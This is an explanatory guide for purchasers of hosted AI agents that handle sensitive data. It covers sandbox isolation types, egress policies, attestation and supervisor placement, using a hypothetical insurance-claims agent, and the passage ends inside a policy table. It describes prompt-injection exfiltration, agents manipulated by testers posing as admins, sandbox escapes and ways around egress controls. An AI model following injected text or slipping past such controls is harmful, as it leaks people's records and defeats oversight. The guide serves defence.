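# Sandboxing and egress attestations as assurance requirements for vendors of AI agents that handle sensitive data

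## What is a purchaser asking for, and what do the terms mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing each step as it goes, such as reading a file, querying a database, running a command, or sending a request to another service. Many companies now sell agents as hosted services. The vendor runs the agent, usually on rented machines, and the purchaser gives the agent access to its data. If that data is medical or financial, the purchaser remains accountable for it while it is in the vendor's system.

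A purchaser of an AI agent that handles sensitive data can ask for two things. One is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes, credentials and networks the agent can reach. The other is evidence about egress, meaning any data that leaves the sandbox. Egress includes questions sent to the language model, calls to outside tools, lookups of internet names and lines written to a remote log. An egress policy lists the destinations and request types open to the agent, and a machine enforces it by refusing everything else. *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, HKU SPACE's guide to Amazon's agent-hosting service, reports that customers in regulated industries consistently ask how a host controls and audits agent traffic.

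A hypothetical health insurer hires a vendor to check the billing codes in 40,000 claim files. The vendor's agent may contact only three systems: the insurer's claims database, the interface of a model provider (the company that runs the language model) and a service that looks up medical codes. For each claim, the agent fetches the file and sends its text to the model provider with instructions. The reply specifies the next action, such as looking up a code. The vendor's program carries out that action and adds the result to the next request. This repeats until the model returns a finding.

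The model runs outside the sandbox, so the contents of the claim files leave the sandbox on nearly every turn, with the insurer's consent. The insurer wants a sandbox with three known openings and some reason to believe that there isn't a fourth.

### Why an agent is not ordinary hosted software

Insurers have sent claim files to outside software for decades. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protections for agents, discusses why agents need anything new. The main reason it gives is that programmers fix the logic of ordinary software in advance and keep it separate from the data, whereas an agent's language model decides which tools to call based on whatever text is in front of it, so data can change what the program does.

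Ordinary software can have injection flaws too. For example, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing commands and data separately. But a language model receives both as one stream of text, and nobody has an equally reliable way to make it treat some of that text only as data.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in material an agent reads steers it into acting against its user. In the insurer's case, a free-text note from a clinic might contain a sentence telling the agent to collect other patients' records and post them to an outside address. Forough and his co-authors cite a similar case, the EchoLeak flaw of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. *Connection Escrow* (2026) applies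 this to egress, noting that an agent's decision to open a connection comes from text it was given, some of which an attacker may have written.

Agents also hold credentials, the keys and tokens that open databases and other services. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% give agents their own identity. With a shared key, the insurer's database log may show that the vendor connected, but not which agent did so or whether it was an agent. Even a well-managed credential that confirms what an agent is cannot guarantee what the agent will do next.

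*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026), a study of agents on shared scientific supercomputers, describes the resulting problem as a "hijacked authorized agent". An attacker who steers such an agent doesn't need to steal a password or break through an access control, because the agent already has valid credentials and passes every identity check. The network's owner has approved the encrypted connection to the model provider, so the data can leave inside it. The same route exists in the insurer's case.

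There is no good general figure for how often this kind of attack succeeds against deployed agents, but testers' reports are not encouraging. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months on agents ranging from coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the team repeatedly found agents open to anyone on the internal network, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on egress, and credentials stored in readable form. Agents regularly complied when testers said they were "debugging" or were "admin users". The most common defence the team met was instructing the model to behave safely, which routinely failed. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or broke, and the remedies include its own sandbox product, so the report is better evidence of how agents fail than of how many do.

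Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) note in *AEGIS* that agents typically pass the model's tool calls straight to the layer that executes them, and that logging an action afterwards does not prevent it. A purchaser therefore cannot assume that a vendor that keeps logs also has a control point.

Two further differences matter over a long job. An agent accumulates conversation history, retrieved documents and its own notes as it works, so details from one patient's claim may still be in its working memory when it opens the next claim. An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent. Forough and his co-authors observe that the user's original limits then remain only as text, which any agent along the chain can alter or misread.

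### Who is involved, and what each can see

The insurer signs a contract with one company but depends on several. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) lists the parties to a hosted agent service in a similar case, a financial-compliance agent that reads employee data, relies on another company's model and calls a fraud-scoring service. Below is the paper's list applied to the insurer.

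| Party | Role in the insurer's case | What it can see | How data could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | The insurer, which owns the claim files | Its own database and that database's logs | It gives the agent access to more records than the job needs |
| Vendor | Writes and runs the agent | Files the agent fetches, its notes, logs and credentials | Careless logging, curious staff, a badly configured sandbox |
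| Model provider | Runs the language model | All the text the agent sends in its requests | It keeps requests, and someone later reads or steals them |
| Tool provider | Runs the medical-code lookup | The text of each query | The agent puts patient details into a query |
| Cloud operator | Rents machines to the vendor | On ordinary machines, whatever is in memory | An insider or intruder with control of the host copies it |

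A tool provider can also do harm through what it sends back, since a compromised lookup service could return hostile instructions instead of a code. The person most likely to attempt prompt injection is not in the table, because that person has no contract with anyone and only needs to get some text into a claim file.

The parties want different things from any evidence. The insurer wants to look closely. The vendor wants the sale and a short security review, and may regard its prompts and code as trade secrets. The model provider has a model to protect and many other customers on the same service. Even an honest vendor may be unable to vouch for what data the model provider keeps or what a cloud employee could read.

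No single kind of evidence covers all of these risks. Hardware protection, as surveyed by Forough et al., mainly guards against the cloud operator by keeping the contents of memory from whoever runs the machine. It does not stop a prompt-injected agent from leaking data through its own outputs, and it ends where the data leaves the protected area. For the insurer, this means it ends at every request to an outside model, unless the model provider has protection of its own.

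### Three things called "attestation"

A purchaser who asks for an attestation may receive any of three different things. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives three definitions of *attestation* from separate fields. They concern signed measurements held in hardware, information about a login device, and a statement that someone has met specified requirements. For an agent service, it is useful to distinguish attestations by who makes the statement and what supports it.

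A vendor can make the statement itself, which NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* calls a first-party attestation or self-attestation. The vendor declares that a control exists, and nobody outside the company checks. Such a statement has some value because it commits the vendor to a definite claim. However, Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, notes that the assurance does not by itself give contractual or other legal guarantees. A purchaser that wants a remedy for a false statement has to write one into the contract.

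US federal agencies had to collect a standard self-attestation form from software producers before using certain products, until the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the rule in January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), called the underlying processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real security investment. Agencies may still use the form. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from a uniform approach to requirements that each agency designs. The memo offers no data on whether producers' statements were true, so its criticism of the forms is a policy judgment rather than an empirical finding.

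An auditor can make the statement. Accountants use "attestation" for engagements in which an independent practitioner examines a company's claims and gives an opinion. The US Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022) describes the result of an examination as "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level. It also notes that parties to a contract that says "audit" may agree to accept less. Under these "agreed-upon procedures", the practitioner performs a set list of checks and reports the findings without an opinion. Hosted-software vendors usually hand over System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, the best known of which is SOC 2. *System and Organization Controls*, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), presents this family of reports as help with the risks of outsourcing.

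A machine can produce the statement through remote attestation. A computer sends a signed report of the software it started with, backed by a key built into its hardware, and someone elsewhere checks the report before trusting the computer. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, gives an example close to the insurer's, in which a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state. Such a report can be far more specific than an auditor's opinion, and minutes old instead of months old. It is also much narrower, because it covers the software on one machine and not the conduct of a company.

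*Software attestations*, from the software supply chain security project SLSA, describes a signed statement about a piece of software and warns against confusing it with remote attestation. A cryptographic signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If the vendor's own server signs a file reading "this agent contacted three destinations", the insurer has a self-attestation that is hard to forge. A signing service adds independent evidence only if it observed the traffic itself and the vendor cannot control what it signs.

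### What "egress attestation" can mean

"Egress attestation" has no standard meaning. None of the NIST definitions concerns outbound traffic, and researchers who work on agents use "attestation" for several different mechanisms. Li and colleagues use "behavioral attestation" to mean monitoring an agent's actions as it runs and checking signed evidence of them against declared limits. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that signs a separate statement for every step of a run, including each call to the model. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), independent parties sign that some precondition holds before an agent may act. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, a now-expired proposal posted with the IETF, describes signed receipts covering agents' actions. A vendor that offers an egress attestation could mean any of these mechanisms or just a written statement from its head of security.

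The sensible course is to ask which claim the evidence supports. An egress attestation, in the sense useful to a purchaser, is signed evidence for one or both of two claims:

- **What the agent could reach.** A particular egress policy was in force, and nothing outside it was open to the agent.
- **What the agent did reach.** During a particular run, the agent made these connections and no others.

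*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same distinction: a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. In a hypothetical example constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent in March. The agent's settings include an approval step, but this doesn't establish that the claim is true, because settings do not record emails.

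The two claims are connected, though. With perfect proof that its three-destination policy was in force throughout the run and that no traffic could bypass it, the insurer would know that no data went directly to a fourth destination, and a list of destinations would add nothing on that point. It would still want the record, because the policy alone cannot show whether the agent sent the lookup service 40,000 short codes or 40,000 patient histories. A clean record of one run shows that the agent did not contact a fourth destination, but the agent may still have been able to, and a sentence in the next claim file may make it try.

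Zhao considers such a claim checkable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. "Our agent is sandboxed" specifies none of them. The insurer could instead ask for a claim that every connection out of the sandbox between the start and end of the run went to a destination listed in version 3 of the egress policy, according to a log kept by a component that the agent cannot alter. One genuine connection to any other destination would contradict this claim. If the log has a gap and no other evidence shows what happened in it, the claim is undecidable, and a purchaser should not treat it as a pass.

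### What the insurer wants to know

Before it releases any files, the insurer has questions about what is possible:

- Which software will handle the claim files, and who can change it during the run?
- Which destinations and request types does the egress policy allow, and what enforces it?
- Can the agent, or the vendor's staff, alter the policy or go round it?
- Do the agent's credentials open these 40,000 files or the whole claims database?
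- What does the model provider keep from each request, and for how long?
- Who else can read the machine's memory, disks and logs?

After the run, the questions are about what happened:

- Which connections did the agent open, when, and how much data went over each?
- Which attempts did the sandbox refuse? (A refused attempt to reach an unknown address may be the first sign of prompt injection.)
- Did the software and the policy that the insurer checked at the start stay in place until the end?
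- Which claim files did the agent read, and did it read any outside the job?
- Who wrote the records, and could the vendor have changed or left out entries?
- Which copies of the data remain, and has the vendor cancelled the agent's credentials?

Others may put similar questions to the insurer. In *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators, litigants and customers to ask after an incident which system acted, under whose authority, with what permissions, and whether the organisation can reconstruct the sequence of events. The firm calls these "evidence questions, not policy questions", and the insurer will struggle to answer them unless it arranged for the records before the run began. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* leave it to the customer to check that a provider's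 attestations meet the customer's own control objectives. For the insurer, that means checking whatever the vendor supplies against these two lists, line by line.

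## What does a sandbox around an agent keep apart?

The insurer's vendor could call its agent "sandboxed" whether it applied a few rules to one program or gave every claim file its own virtual computer. The difference matters most when the agent can run code. For instance, an agent may write and run a short script to read a badly formatted claim. An attacker who has steered such an agent through prompt injection can run their own program on the vendor's machine. An agent with only a few fixed tools, such as "fetch claim" and "look up code", lets an attacker do much less, and NVIDIA's red team advises leaving out command-line tools wherever possible.

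### Five kinds of isolation

To open a file, start another program or send network traffic, a program has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that takes control of the kernel controls the whole machine, so any kernel flaw the agent can reach is a possible way out of the sandbox.

The table below goes roughly from weakest to strongest. The host is the machine the sandbox runs on, and a virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The first four rows follow the comparison in AI Engineer's technical guide *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*.

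| Kind | How it works | What it shares with the host | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process (seccomp and Landlock on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS) | The kernel refuses the program certain system calls, files or connections | The kernel, and anything the program already had open | The kernel and the rules |
| Container | A group of programs gets its own view of files, network and other programs | The kernel | The kernel and the software that starts containers |
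| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A substitute kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles most system calls | The kernel, through a narrower set of calls | gVisor and the host kernel |
| Small VM (Firecracker, Kata Containers) | Each job gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | The physical processor, memory and devices | The software that runs the VM, its simulated devices and the host's management tools |
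| Confidential VM | Hardware also shields the VM's memory from the host | The physical machine, but not readable memory | The processor, its firmware and the software inside the VM |

Kernel rules on a process have a large advantage over checks inside the vendor's own agent program because they cover every program in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an agent program can inspect a tool call before carrying it out, but has no control over what happens once that call starts another program. These rules have gaps, though. Seccomp can block a type of system call but can't read the file name the call refers to. Landlock can restrict access to files, but not to those the program opened before the restriction took effect.

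These rules add very little overhead. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool of this kind that is meant to start in under 10 milliseconds, and argues that containers and VMs are excessive for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. That is a fair point about speed, but a fast start doesn't help if the script attacks the kernel.

Containers are the usual way to package and run software in the cloud, but gVisor's documentation states that "containers are not a sandbox", because a single flaw in the shared kernel can be enough for an escape. gVisor's developers have an interest in this claim, since gVisor is an alternative to plain containers. However, *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, which Sekaran and Selajev wrote for the company that made containers popular, describes the same shared kernel. An escape does not always need a kernel flaw. AI Engineer cites a 2024 bug in runc, a program that starts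 containers, which could leave a container with access to the host's files.

The ranking is rough at this end of the table. Well-built containers also use seccomp, and *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a VM-based sandbox for coding agents, concedes that how Seatbelt compares with a VM depends on which attacks are considered.

gVisor reduces the agent's contact with the host kernel without giving each job a full operating system. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, against 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a reply from the model. Reading files took 20 to 40% longer, which hardly affected response times because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Starting can be slower. AWS Labs, a software project of Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives 60 to 90 seconds for the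 first gVisor sandbox on each new machine. The host kernel still handles some system calls, and for that reason *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor's isolation below that of Kata, which puts each container in its own small VM.

With a small VM, an attacker who takes over the kernel inside the sandbox still has to break the software that runs the VM. Firecracker, AWS's version of that software, is small because it simulates very few devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents, uses Firecracker because it starts VMs fast enough to give every job its own and lets the host choose exactly which channels each VM gets. According to Northflank, a hosting company, small VMs start in about 125 to 300 milliseconds and use under 5 to 10 megabytes of extra memory.

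However, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain an AI model with strong hacking skills. The tester blamed the amount of software an attacker can reach, including seemingly harmless features such as a display. Firecracker leaves out most such features, so the finding is a reason to prefer a stripped-down VM, though it doesn't show that one would contain such a model.

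Speed is a weak excuse for offering the insurer less than a VM. Starting a fresh VM for each claim would add about 300 milliseconds, while a claim that needs three replies from the model already takes between 1.5 and 9 seconds at the speeds in *Caging the Agents*. For all 40,000 claims, the startup time adds up to 3 hours and 20 minutes of machine time, which the vendor can spread over many machines.

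A better argument against giving each container its own VM is that it limits how many containers a machine can run. AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which do this, in November 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists a limit of five sandboxes per virtual processor and a loss of half the compute on machines whose cores run two threads at once. The sandboxes also can't directly access graphics processors, which matters to a vendor that runs its own model.

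The vendor's choice of cloud often determines the type of isolation. In a comparison of services for running AI-written code, InfoQ (2026) found that Cloudflare uses containers, Google uses gVisor, and Microsoft and AWS use small VMs. The insurer has to ask which type of isolation and which setting are in use, because product names don't reliably identify them. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes both gVisor and a small VM under the same product name, and Docker's "Sandboxes" are VMs, although its containers are not.

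### Two directions of protection

Process rules, containers, gVisor and ordinary VMs all protect what is outside the sandbox from the agent. They don't stop someone who administers the host from reading the sandbox's memory, including any claim file the agent has open.

Unlike a sandbox, a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the job inside it from the machine's operator, who is meant to be unable to read or alter its memory. The protection is built into the hardware, and a confidential VM is a whole VM inside a TEE. AWS sells the two protections as separate settings. According to *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), "isolated mode" protects the host and neighbouring jobs from a compromised sandbox, while "confidential mode" also protects the job from host administrators. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running containers,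 included both protections in one release as different features. Its confidential containers for AI on customers' own hardware had full production support, while its VM sandbox for agents was a preview.

Like any VM, a confidential VM also separates the agent from the host's kernel. But shielding the VM's memory does not stop a hijacked agent from sending out patient records itself.

TEEs also differ in which operators they exclude. The vendor rents a machine from AWS, and according to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* (2025), even an administrator of that machine can't reach data inside an enclave, an isolated VM with no storage or outside network of its own. This protects the insurer from the vendor's staff, but the insurer still has to trust AWS, which writes and runs the software that enforces the boundary. An insurer worried about the cloud company itself needs a TEE that also hides data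 from the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. Red Hat says its confidential containers do this.

It is unclear how much this protection slows an agent. AWS claims "near-native" compute and memory performance for Nitro Sandboxes, but that is the seller's description, not a benchmark result.

The insurer may need both to contain the agent and to keep data from the host's operator. "Sandboxed" in a sales document usually means only that the vendor has contained the agent. If the insurer can't have both protections at once, containment should normally come first, because anyone who can get a sentence into a claim file can attempt prompt injection, while reading a host's memory takes privileged access to the machine. Protection from the operator should come first if the insurer has a particular reason to distrust the operator or a legal duty to keep data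 from it.

### Where the supervisor sits

The supervisor checks each request from the agent against the policy and allows or refuses it. The supervisor's location determines what an attacker must break to switch it off.

The weakest place for a control is inside the agent's own reasoning, as an instruction in the prompt or a second model that reviews the first. NVIDIA's testers routinely got round such defences. A separate program in the same container or VM is better, but code that gains administrator rights there can stop the program or edit its settings. If the supervisor runs on the host, outside the VM, an attacker has to escape the VM first. AI Engineer notes that Firecracker's guidance leaves traffic filtering to the host. A supervisor on a different machine can keep working even if an attacker takes over the host, provided that all traffic has to pass through the supervisor and the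 host holds no credentials for changing it.

Ordinary software on the supervisor's machine is a risk too. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* describes signing services that hold a company's most valuable key but share a host with logging tools and web routers that don't need it. Microsoft sees the same pattern in agent systems that hand out credentials or check policy rules. Each extra program adds to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

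When the supervisor runs on the host, containing the agent conflicts with protecting its data from the host's operator. The agent can't tamper with the supervisor there, but the operator can. If the insurer wants a confidential VM because it doesn't trust the operator, it can't rely on that operator's supervisor to limit egress. The supervisor then needs to run in its own protected environment or on a machine that someone else controls.

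The industry standard for containers requires the host to apply all settings before the program starts, and not to create the container if any setting can't be applied. A vendor's supervisor should work the same way, so that a mistake in the egress policy stops the job instead of letting it run unrestricted.

### The NVIDIA red team's mandatory controls

A strong boundary can still have badly chosen openings. NVIDIA's red team treats three controls as mandatory, based on the attacks its testers have carried out:

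1. **Block network connections except to known destinations.** Otherwise an attacker can send data out or open a remote session on the machine.
2. **Block file writes outside the agent's workspace.** Computers run some files automatically, such as the start-up script of a command line. An agent that can add a line to one of these files can get its code run later, possibly outside the sandbox.
3. **Block all changes to the agent's configuration, even inside the workspace.** Configuration files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, and they can shape everything the agent does afterwards. Only a person editing the file directly should be able to change it.

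The team wrote this guidance for coding agents on developers' own machines, but it also applies to the insurer's agent. There, the workspace is one claim file and some scratch space, and the configuration includes the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the egress policy.

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not make it mandatory. Its three mandatory controls block the simple techniques that its testers saw in practice, while attacks on the kernel take more skill. The insurer still has good reason to insist on a separate kernel for a hosted service, because a kernel flaw on a vendor's server may expose every customer's work, while one on a developer's laptop exposes only one person's.

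NVIDIA also warns against letting the system remember approvals, because a later attack can use an exception that a person allowed once for a good reason.

### Openings that are easy to overlook

Mounting makes a folder from outside the sandbox appear inside it. If the vendor mounts a folder with all 40,000 claim files, every job can read all of them, however strong the VM is. Docker makes such folders writable by default. A read-only setting stops changes through that mount, but the agent still sees the live files, not a copy. Passing in one file per job is safer.

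A sandbox can also leave credentials exposed. Programmers often store keys in a program's environment settings, where any code the agent runs can read them. In NVIDIA's tests, egress limits stopped the team from sending stolen keys out over the network, but agents still disclosed them in the chat window. A common remedy is to have a separate program add the key to each request, so the agent never holds it.

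In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that if the agent still writes the web address under this remedy, an attacker can make it send a request, with the key attached, to the wrong place. McKerchar proposes a tool that fixes the request's destination and form, so that the agent supplies only a value such as a claim number. A hijacked agent can still misuse whatever access it legitimately has, so its token should cover only the files in the job and expire when the job ends.

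Some agents keep notes between jobs. McKerchar compares a poisoned note to a back door because the agent reloads it in every later session. Keeping state can be a selling point; AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* advertises "stateful" environments for AI-written code. Vendors may also keep a pool of ready-made sandboxes to avoid slow starts, as Red Hat's product does. An unused sandbox is harmless, but one returned to the pool after use without a full rebuild may carry one customer's data into another's job.

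Another customer's program on the same host can also infer an agent's data through side channels, such as the timing of shared hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that AWS customers never share the processor's fastest caches or run threads on the same group of processor cores. But AWS's customer here is the vendor, so this promise does not separate different purchasers' jobs that the vendor runs on one rented machine. gVisor's *Resource Model* says that several sandboxes can share host memory for the same file, and it does not rule out side channels. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* advises against letting jobs take turns on one graphics processor, because the processor does not fully isolate them.

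NVIDIA accepts either a new sandbox for each task or a rebuild on a schedule, such as weekly. A weekly rebuild would let several days of medical claims accumulate in one sandbox, so the insurer should ask for a new sandbox per claim. Deleting a sandbox does not delete its saved snapshots, the vendor's logs or anything the model provider has kept, so the vendor needs to account for each of these separately.

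### What the vendor should be able to describe

AI Engineer recommends describing a sandbox as a contract made up of "enforceable claims, not a technology label". For the insurer's agent, a good hypothetical description could look like this:

| Question | The vendor's answer |
|---|---|
| What enters? | One claim file at a time, as a read-only copy, plus a named version of the agent and its instructions |
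| What leaves? | Requests to the claims database, the model provider and the code-lookup service. The finding for each claim goes back to the claims database |
| What can the agent's access open? | Only the claim files in this job. A separate program holds the token, which expires when the job ends |
| What persists? | The findings, and the supervisor's log for 90 days. The vendor deletes the VM and its scratch files after each claim, and the agent keeps no notes. The model provider keeps requests for up to 30 days |
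| Who can change the settings? | Two named engineers acting together, after telling the insurer. Nothing inside the sandbox can change them |
| What separates this job from other customers? | A Firecracker VM for each claim, on machines that run only the insurer's jobs |
| Who else can read the memory? | The vendor's host administrators and the cloud operator, because this is not a confidential VM |
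| What if the agent escapes its VM? | It finds no credentials on the host, and its traffic still has to pass a supervisor on another machine |

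## How is an agent's outbound traffic limited, and what can a limit not stop?

A supervisor normally limits an agent's traffic with a default-deny policy, which refuses every connection except those on a list. Blocking only known bad destinations fails as soon as an attacker sets up a new address. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for the hosting company Vercel, Tuttle (2026) points out that a hijacked program doesn't need to break out of its VM if it can send whatever it can read to an outside server.

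A purchaser can't assume that a sandbox restricts outbound traffic by default. Vercel's sandbox gives code unrestricted access to the public internet unless the customer chooses a stricter mode. Restrictive settings can also fail. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records a since-patched bug that could leave a sandbox's network open when its list of permitted domains was empty.

### One request, step by step

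NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, is a useful example because its documentation covers each stage of a request. Suppose the insurer's agent tries to look up a billing code. The steps below come from NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* and *Customize Sandbox Policies*.

1. A program in the sandbox tries to contact the lookup service. The sandbox has its own private network with a single exit, which leads to the supervisor. In OpenShell this is a proxy, a program that passes on traffic for others. Software that ignores its proxy settings still can't reach anything else.
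2. The supervisor asks the kernel which program is calling. It takes a cryptographic hash of that program on first use, and refuses the connection if the program later changes.
3. The supervisor compares the destination and the calling program with the policy. Both have to match the same entry. If only the lookup tool may contact the lookup service, another program in the sandbox can't use that entry.
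4. The supervisor, not the agent, turns the service's name into a numeric address. It rejects addresses on internal networks unless the policy makes an exception, so a permitted name can't lead to an internal database or to the cloud's own management services.
5. The supervisor decrypts the request, using a certificate authority created for this one sandbox, and checks the method (for example, read or write) and the path, which is the part of a web address after the site's name. It can also check the values that follow the path, such as a version number.
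6. The supervisor replaces a placeholder in the request with the real credential.
7. The supervisor encrypts the request again and forwards it, or returns an error if the request broke a rule. For each blocked connection, it logs the destination, the program and the reason, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026).

The hash in step 2 detects whether someone swaps the program during the run. It doesn't show that the program was the right one to begin with unless it is compared with a value from another source.

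The agent sends calls to the model to a special local address, which the supervisor handles before it consults the list of destinations. According to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026), a router removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the vendor's real key. This protects the key and also ensures that every request sent this way goes to the vendor's account, which a list of destinations can't do because it identifies the model provider but not the account. NVIDIA warns against also listing the provider as an ordinary destination, since the agent could then reach it with some other key. The insurer can check for such a listing by reading the policy.

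Credential substitution can also fail. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a now-fixed flaw in Docker's sandboxes that could send a developer's real key to an attacker.

### Settings that change what the supervisor does

A vendor can run OpenShell and truthfully report that all traffic passes through a default-deny proxy, even though the proxy blocks much less than the insurer expects. In the version that *Security Best Practices* describes, the rules on methods and paths only log violations by default, and the supervisor still forwards the request. To block such requests, the vendor has to switch each entry to enforcement. NVIDIA recommends starting in logging mode so that a mistake in the rules doesn't break the agent's work. That is reasonable during a trial on invented claims, but the vendor should switch to enforcement before the agent handles real ones.

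If an entry doesn't specify a protocol, the supervisor checks only the destination and the program, then passes on whatever the program sends without inspecting it. Many programs query databases in a language called SQL, and NVIDIA states that OpenShell doesn't yet meaningfully enforce rules on SQL. A direct connection to the insurer's claims database would therefore let the agent run any query its credential permits. The insurer should instead connect the agent to the database through a small web service that accepts only two kinds of request, one to read a given claim and one to submit a finding.

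People can also widen the policy during a run. In NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package built on OpenShell, a request to an unlisted destination prompts an operator to approve or deny it, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. An approved destination stays open until someone destroys the sandbox. NVIDIA's own red team argues that systems should never remember approvals, which is the better policy for protected data. The operator would be one of the vendor's employees, possibly under pressure to finish a job, and the insurer would be relying on that person's judgment about each unfamiliar address. Using a new sandbox for each claim limits the damage, but the insurer can instead require the vendor to refuse all unlisted destinations without asking anyone.

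A policy tightened during a run doesn't always take effect at once. In OpenShell, a new rule applies to the next connection or the next web request that the supervisor reads, but doesn't interrupt a raw stream that is already open. If the insurer suspects a leak, the vendor should shut down the VM as well as change the policy.

A supervisor that decrypts requests to inspect them can read every claim that passes through it, so the insurer also has to trust the supervisor's administrators. Tuttle explains that, for most permitted connections, Vercel's firewall reads only the site's name from the unencrypted start of the exchange. It decrypts traffic only for domains where the customer wants to add credentials or forward requests. This exposes less data to the supervisor, but a firewall that reads only the site's name can't tell a lookup of one code from an upload of a patient's history. The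 insurer should prefer inspection for the code-lookup service, because those requests ought to contain nothing sensitive.

### Exits that a purchaser may overlook

A policy can only restrict traffic that reaches the supervisor, and it can't control what a recipient does with the data. The table lists six exit routes that a vendor's network diagram may leave out or show as harmless.

| Exit | What can leave | Why the egress policy may not help | What to ask for |
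|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the model | The full text of a claim, on nearly every turn | The job depends on this connection, so the policy has to allow it | Short retention or none, and a list of who can read requests |
| Tools and connectors | Whatever the agent puts in a query | Some helper programs run outside the sandbox, with their own network access | Every connector inside the sandbox, or under an egress policy of its own |
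| Name lookups | The name the agent asks about, which can itself contain data | The vendor may leave lookups open even when it restricts connections | A check against the policy before anyone resolves the name |
| Telemetry (automatic usage and error reports) | Fragments of the claim the agent was handling when an error occurred | The vendor's software may send reports from the host, not the sandbox | No reports from the sandbox, and only counts and timings from the host |
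| Support access | Files and screens that the vendor's engineers open, and claims they copy into a support ticket | The engineers' connection may not pass through the supervisor | No standing access, and the insurer's approval for each session |
| Subcontractors | Anything the first recipient passes on | The policy stops at the first recipient | A list of subcontractors, notice of changes, and the same limits in their contracts |

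The call to the model deserves the most attention because it carries the most sensitive text. Some model providers can also run web searches and other tools on their own servers. If the vendor enables these tools, the provider's servers may contact other sites for the agent, and the insurer's supervisor sees only an ordinary call to the model.

Purchasers have mostly had to trust what providers say they do with the requests they receive, though some testing is now possible. In November 2026, Vercel (2026) introduced "canary audits" on its service for routing requests to model providers. The audits are meant to detect providers that read prompts for any purpose other than producing the reply. In security, a canary is planted material that gives a signal when someone touches it. Such a test can catch a provider that misuses prompts, but the absence of a signal doesn't prove that the provider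 deleted them.

Connectors are easy to miss because they look like part of the agent. NVIDIA's red team found that many products apply the sandbox only when the agent runs a command. Connectors and scripts triggered by events often run outside it. The insurer's vendor could therefore have a strict policy for the agent that doesn't cover the connector that fetches the insurer's claims.

Name lookups need care because each one sends a message outside the sandbox, even if no connection follows. NVIDIA's red team recommends sending lookups only to designated, trusted name servers. This gives limited protection, since a trusted server may still forward a lookup for an unfamiliar name to whoever runs that domain. OpenShell resolves a name only after its policy has allowed the connection, and Vercel applies its list of permitted domains to lookups too. Either approach is better than relying on a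 trusted server alone.

### The insurer's egress policy in full

Here is a hypothetical egress policy for the insurer's agent. Its limits apply per claim because the vendor starts a new VM for each one.

| Destination | Program that may call it | Requests allowed | Data the line may carry | Limit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims database (reading) | Claim fetcher | Read the one claim assigned to this VM | The claim number | 2 requests |
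| Claims database (writing) | Result writer | Submit a finding in a fixed form | The claim number, a result from a fixed list, the billing codes in question and an explanation of up to 500 characters | 1 request |
| Model provider | Agent program, through the supervisor's model route | Send text to one specified model, with file storage, web search and other provider-run tools switched off | The current claim, the agent's instructions and the results of code lookups | 10 requests |
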